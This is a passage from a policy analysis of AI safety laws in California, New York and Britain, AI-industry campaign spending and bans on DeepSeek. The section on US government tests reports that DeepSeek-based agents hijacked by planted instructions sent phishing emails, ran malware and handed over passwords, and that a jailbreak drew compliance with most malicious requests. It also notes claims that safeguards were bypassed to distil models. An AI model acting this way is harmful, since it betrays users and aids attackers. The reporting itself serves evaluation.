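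When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

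Both large and smaller developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers.

The law does not set a safety standard that models must meet. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that, without a law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes.

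The China argument depends on rules causing a significant delay, so it was weak against SB 53 if Anthropic was right about existing practice. A developer that already writes safety reports loses little time by publishing them.

### How the bill shrank

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, also wrote SB 53 and had to weaken it to get it passed. The committee's analysis lists the changes he made to satisfy opponents. He dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Most kinds of critical incident now count only if they cause actual harm. The bill also stopped cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier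 models.

The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted more amendments. Their joint letter mentioned DeepSeek, but for nearly the opposite purpose from David Sacks. They wrote that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models", as DeepSeek had shown, so the law should look at a model's risks instead of its developer's revenue. Their complaint was that SB 53 left out small developers whose models could be just as dangerous, not that it would help DeepSeek.

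They came closer to the China argument when they warned that "foreign adversaries" might get hold of the risk summaries that companies sent to the state. A state can address this fear of theft by keeping the summaries secure. SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law and lets developers remove sensitive national security information from what they publish.

Campaign groups that opposed state AI laws in general made the argument more plainly. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project said that hurrying into a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", Transformer reports. California's senate approved the final text of SB 53 anyway, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

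### Why Newsom signed this bill and not the last one

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million |
| Before release | Assess the model for critical harms, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the company's own risk assessments |
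| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped during negotiations |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

For a model that used $100 million of computing power, a first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

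Wiener wrote both bills and the same legislature passed them, but Newsom vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second in 2025. Between those decisions, DeepSeek's R1 made the China argument far more prominent. If fear of China had been behind the veto, Newsom should have been even less willing to sign a safety law in 2025. The obvious reason he signed is that the second bill had lighter requirements.

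His first objection to SB 1047, that it might miss small but dangerous models, explains the change less well. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and then excuses many developers above it from most of the duties. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had advised against thresholds based on company size, and it too gave DeepSeek as its example. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend better definitions every year, which partly addresses this objection. But if small models had been his main worry, he would have had good reason to veto SB 53 as well. He was probably more concerned about what SB 1047 would have made large companies do.

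Newsom had asked in 2024 for rules based on evidence, and in June 2025 his experts gave him a report that recommended transparency and incident reporting. In his veto message, he had also pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. Since then, Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and his administration had renamed the institute and moved its mission closer to industry's wishes, so a Democratic governor had more reason to act alone. In his signing message, quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025), Newsom spoke of California's leadership and of "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". He also wrote that the law would help the state respond quickly to critical safety incidents (*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025).

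The comparison can't show exactly how much the lighter text mattered, but it makes it hard to believe that the China argument decided either outcome. The argument could still have had an indirect effect by frightening legislators into weakening the bill. But the amendments dealt with penalties, audits, confidentiality and the number of companies covered. Businesses ask for relief on these points in almost any negotiation over regulation, and they would have done so here even without Chinese competition in AI.

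### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the first moratorium. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former computer engineer, sponsored it in the state assembly. The act required developers of large frontier models to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

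After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Hochul proposed changes to scale it back, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the original bill under an agreement that legislators would pass her changes the following year. Her version cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Briefly's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. It kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days. Otherwise the New York law would closely follow SB 53, wrote Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. Eden, writing for the law firm Burgher Gray, expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

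In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In her public statement, reported by the IAPP, she referred to "common-sense regulations that protect the public". In the same statement, Bores said the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation.

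The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws seems to have affected the final terms of the New York law more than its warnings about China did. Hochul's changes brought the law closer to SB 53, so a company that had prepared for SB 53 would find much of the New York law familiar. States can reduce the patchwork by copying one another, which is a reply to one of the stronger arguments for preemption.

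Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The order's threats evidently did not deter her, but New York is a weaker test of the China argument than California. Hochul had not vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, as Newsom had in California, and a Democratic governor may gain more than she loses by defying Trump.

### The campaign funds

In August 2025, the investors and executives who opposed these laws started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. SB 53 was then nearing its final votes, and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. The network's organisers planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

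Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to fight any policy that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation, or slow the spread of AI's benefits. It would also oppose the people who supported such policies. The promise lists China with two complaints that are more typical of business, and it doesn't specify which policies would help China.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy instead of candidates and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend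 millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Meta set up its own funds. Transformer describes one super PAC for AI policy in California and another for state candidates who share the company's views. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and other state offices. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, which made the China argument most directly to the public. In 2025 the project ran television and Facebook advertisements warning of an AI race with China and urging Americans to protect their "competitive edge".

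A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and supports states keeping the power to regulate AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm on condition that the money did not go to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC arm. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office notes that both networks favour some safeguards, including protections for children.

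### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the June Democratic primary would in effect decide the winner. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Newsday (2026) reported that his AI legislation had angered the group. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total on the race, the most expensive House primary of the year.

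Bores came second to Micah Lasher, with 35% to Lasher's 39% when most of the vote had been counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Bores told supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," but said powerful people had decided to make an example of him (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

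Bores's loss does not prove that industry money can punish a legislator for writing a safety law. Nearly twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him. Lasher also had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and two other well-known candidates split the vote. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so although Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, he lost to another supporter of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes the result as unlikely to deter future candidates from the issue.

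The network may have cared more about deterrence than about the seat. An observer interviewed for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI policy, but that the winning side could use the result to send a message to other politicians. Anyone thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and possibly even more in support.

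### How the groups fared in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, but they were cautious after the primaries. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. He linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The table, based on figures from Sataua, shows some of the closer races they entered.

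| Race | Candidate supported | Supporting network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and a pro-data centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
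| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

In South Carolina the support became a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That gives Public First too much credit, because most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Democrats won both houses that night, and party explains these results at least as well as AI policy does. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races, but it combines AI groups with the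 cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more.

Leading the Future did better in primaries for safe seats. In Texas, three candidates it supported won Republican nominations, and American Mission paid for nearly half of the primary advertising for one of them, Chris Gober. A government professor told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were trying to elect "kindred spirits" instead of converting opponents. This strategy can produce friendly votes in Congress even in a bad year. Still, Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors.

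### What the advertisements talked about

The advertisement for Gober is a rare case of a campaign fund using China to win votes. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", but did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements from AI super PACs left AI out, at a time when polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it. One for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised to advance "American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

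The funds adapted their messages to their audience. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Gober as a MAGA warrior, while its Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA".

China appeared more often on the candidates' own websites, where Steinmann wanted to cut regulations to keep America ahead of China in AI. But candidates whom Public First supported also talked about beating China. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, wanted export controls on chips to win the race with China, and a federal AI law that left state laws in place. Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, also wanted tighter export controls, and better security at AI laboratories.

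Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington. Some advertisements dealt with children's safety, the dangers of AI or its use to deny people health care. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that they had found a winning one should be treated with some caution. But campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, so they had evidently concluded that voters cared about these subjects.

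California and New York passed AI safety laws despite the China argument, and Newsom signed SB 53 when the argument was more prominent than it was when he issued his veto. The argument probably did not cause the cuts to either bill, because companies had ordinary business reasons to want smaller fines and fewer duties. Leading the Future used the argument to justify a campaign against state regulation, but mostly talked about other subjects when it had to win votes.

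## Bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps

While technology companies were warning that safety rules would help China, governments in America, Europe and Asia were restricting Chinese AI. Most of these governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices because it sends users' data to China. Congress considered stronger measures, including a bill that might have made it a crime to download a Chinese model. Some Americans who backed such restrictions opposed safety rules for American developers, while others supported them.

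### Who banned DeepSeek, and why

The US Navy told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, four days after the company released R1. FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, described a "growing international consensus" by July, when the Czech government restricted DeepSeek (FDD, 2025).

| Who acted | When | What they restricted | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, NASA and a Pentagon IT agency | January 2025 | Use by staff | Security and privacy |
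| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data | DeepSeek did not explain how it handled personal data |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | State devices | Data harvesting |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Public agencies | Leaks of information to China |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government devices and systems | National security |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Government computers, then new downloads by the public until April | Data collection and possible leaks |
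| New York | 10 February 2025 | State devices and networks | Surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | State devices and networks | Data security |
| US Commerce Department | March 2025 | Department devices | Security of its systems |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to act against the app in Germany | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
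| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | State administration | The Chinese state's access to data |
| US Department of Homeland Security | July 2026, published in October | Systems and purchases of civilian federal agencies | Data sent to China, possible malware |

CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy among the countries that kept the app off government devices, but the Italian order protected everyone in the country. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator had also blocked ChatGPT over personal data for about a month in 2023, so it is unlikely to have been trying to help the United States beat China. The Italian and Berlin regulators both applied the GDPR, which Vance had described in Paris as a burden on American companies.

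The American bans had a precedent in TikTok, which Congress ordered off federal devices in December 2022. When Texas banned DeepSeek, it also banned several other apps with Chinese links, including some for trading shares. Federal regulators later banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. American officials were mainly worried about Chinese surveillance and sabotage, as they had been for years, so their bans extended to products with little bearing on an AI race.

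### Three bills in Congress

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025. The bill, modelled on the TikTok law, would have required the White House budget office to write rules for removing DeepSeek from federal devices, with exceptions for national security work and research. Congress didn't pass it, but much of what it proposed happened by other means.

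In December 2025 Congress banned DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems as part of the annual defence act. Republican leaders had just dropped from the same act their plan to preempt state AI laws in the name of beating China.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would cover more companies. It would ban AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in federal agencies, with narrow exceptions. Its House sponsor, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the committee on competition with China. He was still asking Congress to pass the bill in October 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

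In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much more drastic bill. It would have banned imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research. The import ban covered intellectual property, so critics warned that an American who downloaded R1 could face prison. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. This was a pure form of the race frame, in which any Chinese gain is an American loss. The bill never became law. *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that by July 2026 American companies were increasingly using Chinese models to save money, and that the government wanted to restrict this.

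### The Homeland Security order

The broadest American ban came from the administration, under a 2018 law that lets it exclude risky suppliers from federal purchasing. Under the order, described in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' tools built on its models. An agency has 60 days to request an exception and must give a compelling reason, such as a mission it could not otherwise carry out. The Department of Homeland Security dated the order 24 July but made it public only in October. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

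The department described DeepSeek as "privately-owned", whereas OpenAI had called it "state-controlled" in its Action Plan submission. The department worried that Chinese law lets the government obtain data from private companies, so it could use prompts typed by federal employees as intelligence. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security".

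*US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month before the date on the order, the White House held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, even though a panel of officials had cleared the listing. Blacklisting would probably have hurt DeepSeek more as a competitor than losing a few federal users. The administration's choice fits a fear of espionage better than a determination to win the race above all else.

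### The House committee's case

Moolenaar's committee had made the fullest official case against the company on 16 April 2025, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). It made four findings:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.
- It secretly manipulates answers to suit the Communist Party, as Chinese law requires.
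- It very probably trained its model on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, in breach of their owners' terms.
- It appears to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that now need an export licence.

Part of the first finding is beyond dispute, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy says that the company stores data in China. The connection to China Mobile is less certain. A security company had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page, but the committee conceded that the extent of any transmission was "unconfirmed".

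The committee relied heavily on OpenAI for its claim about distillation. OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It was a competitor asking for restrictions on Chinese AI, but also one of the few organisations able to check the claim. The claim became stronger in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The Homeland Security order does not rely on this accusation.

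The committee opened by citing an unnamed American AI executive who thought the American lead was closer to three months than 18. Sacks had used a similar estimate to argue for fewer rules, but the committee used this one to ask for more, including controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, location verification built into chips, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. It also wanted a federal agency to develop security standards for frontier developers, to protect their models from theft and distillation. Concern about the race with China thus led the committee's Republicans to propose new standards for American laboratories, though not standards for preventing accidents.

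### What the government's tests found

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which the AI Action Plan had called for. The center compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

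It found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The center tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those using the American frontier models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

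On censorship, the center counted four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had still risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He had an obvious interest in promoting American products, and some of the findings did not hold for a newer model that the center tested in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that model cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two.

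Later tests showed that Chinese models also differ from one another. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack and jailbreak than other open-weight Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act would apply by country, even though a ban based on these faults would have to be decided model by model.

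### Why a ban on the app misses the model

DeepSeek's app sends a user's question to a server in China, where the model produces the answer. A government can interrupt this by deleting the app, blocking the web address or asking Apple and Google to stop offering downloads.

But because R1 is an open-weight model, people can also run it on their own computers or rent it from an American cloud company, so that their questions never reach DeepSeek. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of the risks of propaganda and of data going to China. Microsoft still offered R1 to customers on its own cloud.

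Each ground for a ban therefore has to be considered twice, once for the app and once for a copy of the model.

| Ground | DeepSeek's app | A copy run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Applies | Does not apply if the computer sends nothing out |
| Censorship | Applies | Applies in part, because biases from training remain |
| Security flaws | Applies to both the app and the model | The app's flaws disappear but the model's remain |
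| Capability | A weak model is a poor purchase | The same |

The House committee described two levels of censorship. An automatic filter can erase an answer before the user sees it, and the model itself has learned to favour certain views. Running the model outside the app removes only the filter. Training can affect more than political answers. A November brief by FDD (2025) describes research in which DeepSeek's top model normally wrote code about as secure as that of its Western competitors. When researchers said the software was for Uyghurs or Tibet, for example, the code often contained holes that would let hackers steal data or take over a system.

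A local copy can also be more dangerous than the app, because its owner can remove its safeguards. NIST (2026) warned that this is true of open-weight models in general, which include American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Homeland Security tried to close the gap by including other companies' tools built on DeepSeek. But its main evidence concerned data collected on DeepSeek's own servers, which an American company doesn't use when it runs its own copy of the model. For those tools, the department had to rely on its weaker claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Enforcement is also difficult, since a supplier can modify an open model and sell it under another name. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called such tools a major tracking challenge. DeepSeek is also only one source of open Chinese models.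 Several Chinese companies released open-weight models in early 2026 that anyone could download (CNAS, 2026).

### Strict rules for DeepSeek, light ones for American companies

Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025. Six weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have placed duties on developers of high-risk AI and businesses using their systems, saying the bill would harm jobs and investment. The Trump administration similarly ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek but left testing voluntary for American developers in its Action Plan. OpenAI had also asked for relief from state laws and suggested barring risky Chinese models from data centres in partner countries.

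Other politicians supported both restrictions on Chinese AI and safety rules for AI developers. Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek from New York's government devices and later signed the RAISE Act. Hawley, after trying to cut AI ties with China, joined the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 to propose that developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Few senators feared China more than Hawley, but he evidently did not think such tests would make America lose the AI race.

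Those who wanted only the bans can reply that the two policies address different risks. Through DeepSeek's app, a hostile government could read what officials type or influence what they are told. American companies answer to American courts and have no duty to help Chinese intelligence, so requiring them to test for catastrophic risks would do nothing about that danger. Removing DeepSeek from government computers also takes nothing from American developers, and may bring them customers, while a testing duty could slow them down. Someone who wants America to win can therefore consistently support the bans and oppose the testing duty.

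This defence works well for data and censorship but not for the government's findings on hijacking and jailbreaking, which concern how a model behaves, regardless of who made it. A ban on government devices does not stop criminals from using a jailbroken model on their own. American models did much better on these tests, but officials knew that only because they had tested both. Moolenaar called the Homeland Security order a "commonsense AI guardrail". Supporters of mandatory testing could say the same of a rule requiring every developer to check for the flaws the government had found in DeepSeek.

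"Beat China" arguments supported regulation of Chinese AI, most clearly in Hawley's bill and the House committee's recommendations. They probably did not cause the device bans, because fear of Chinese surveillance had already been enough to ban TikTok. A person could consistently support those bans and oppose domestic testing requirements, but not if their case for the bans relied on security flaws that only testing had revealed.

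## Britain and the European Union: competitiveness as the reason for fewer rules

While European regulators were acting against DeepSeek's app, Britain and the European Union were dropping or postponing AI rules. The British government had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not published a bill. The EU abandoned a proposed law on liability for AI in 2025 and delayed part of its AI Act in 2026. Both wanted to be more competitive, but usually with the United States rather than China.

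### Britain's AI plan of January 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked the investor Matt Clifford to write the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and published it on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Kyle warned in his foreword that Britain risked falling behind the advances made "in the USA and China". He presented both countries as leaders to keep up with and did not describe China as a threat.

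Clifford did not expect Britain to overtake either of them. He wanted it to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with strong companies in some parts of the industry and enough influence over how others built the technology. His recommendations covered computing power, data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in public services and business. They included expanding public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating zones where developers could get planning approval for data centres faster.

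Clifford called Britain's light approach to regulation a strength compared with "other more regulated jurisdictions", by which he probably meant mainly the EU. But he thought the EU was ahead on copyright, and his clearest request for a looser law was for British rules on copying works to train AI to be "at least as competitive as the EU".

He wrote that it was essential for the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, and he did not ask it to drop its promise to do so. He also wrote that any rules should preserve the trust that the AI Safety Institute had built with developers. The institute tests models before release, but only because companies let it. By late 2026, ministers were citing the need to protect that access as a reason not to legislate.

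### From AI safety to AI security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The institute gained a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the defence ministry's science laboratory. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

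The announcement mentions neither China nor the United States. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek at the Munich Security Conference, but as an example of "how sudden, how unpredictable, innovation can be" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Leaving out bias may have pleased the Trump administration, which regarded much work on bias as ideological. The new name also suited the British government, which had just refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it found the text too weak on security.

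Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and on severe risks this seems to have been largely true. A ministerial statement ten days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025) kept possible danger "from the models themselves" within the institute's remit, alongside deliberate misuse. By June 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the defence partnership, warning that frontier models have security flaws that make them risky in military use. That worry about the institute's direction is reasonable, but the renaming removed no rules, because the institute had never had the power to impose any.

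### The bill that did not appear

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour kept its promise on deepfakes, but it had already weakened the promise of binding regulation by the King's Speech that July, when the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

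In February 2025 anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025)). The anonymous sources' account is the best evidence that American pressure affected the timing, because they belonged to the governing party, while Holmes had his own AI bill to promote.

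In June, The Guardian reported another delay of at least a year, this time so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. In July, the government was still promising to legislate. In November, Holmes called its approach "wait and see" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

Lord Harper, another Conservative, pressed for an explanation in a debate on 4 June, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Lady Lloyd, the minister, replied that AI had many applications and that existing regulators understood their own sectors. The government therefore preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", for instance through the bodies that oversee medicines or legal services.

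Leaving AI to sector regulators is sensible for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but it does not help much with a model that could assist a terrorist, because no sector regulator can make a developer test for that before release. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, made the same objection. Lloyd's answer also doesn't explain the change of policy, because AI had just as wide a range of uses in 2024, when Labour promised to regulate AI developers.

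Lady Alexander, also from Labour, said, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth". Lord Markham, an opposition Conservative, came closest to the China argument, though he did not name China. He called AI a "winner-takes-all world" and recalled how a small Spanish army with better technology had defeated the Aztecs. He did not want Britain to restrict itself unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same rules.

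The government's main proposal was a growth bill to help companies test new products under relaxed rules. The government had not yet published the text, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that successful trials could lead ministers to set aside the relevant laws permanently. When peers asked again about AI legislation in July, a minister once more pointed to the bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

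### The fear of losing American models

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents built by American companies had attacked government websites in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a fringe event at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacked the power stations and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

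A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) said Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copied works without a licence would risk being sued but would not normally commit a crime. Even if Narayan was right, his claim undermined the growth argument, because rules for frontier developers could not slow British ones down if nobody could build a frontier model in Britain.

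Ministers left open the possibility of legislation. Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In a speech on 12 October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but said no country could deal with AI alone, partly because companies were releasing powerful models openly (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The same day he told Parliament that the government was considering adding AI to a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords. He also said officials had spent recent weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

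The government proposed its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure that would help officials learn how AI security incidents happened and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in the critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause in the same bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith's reading is right, a law on another subject may give Britain some of the powers Labour promised.

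*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British law. For example, the government could not demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing it, and companies had no general duty to report AI incidents. The MPs argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. They described China as a source of open-weight models that are cheap to adopt and hard to control after release, and gave this as a reason for Britain to improve its safeguards.

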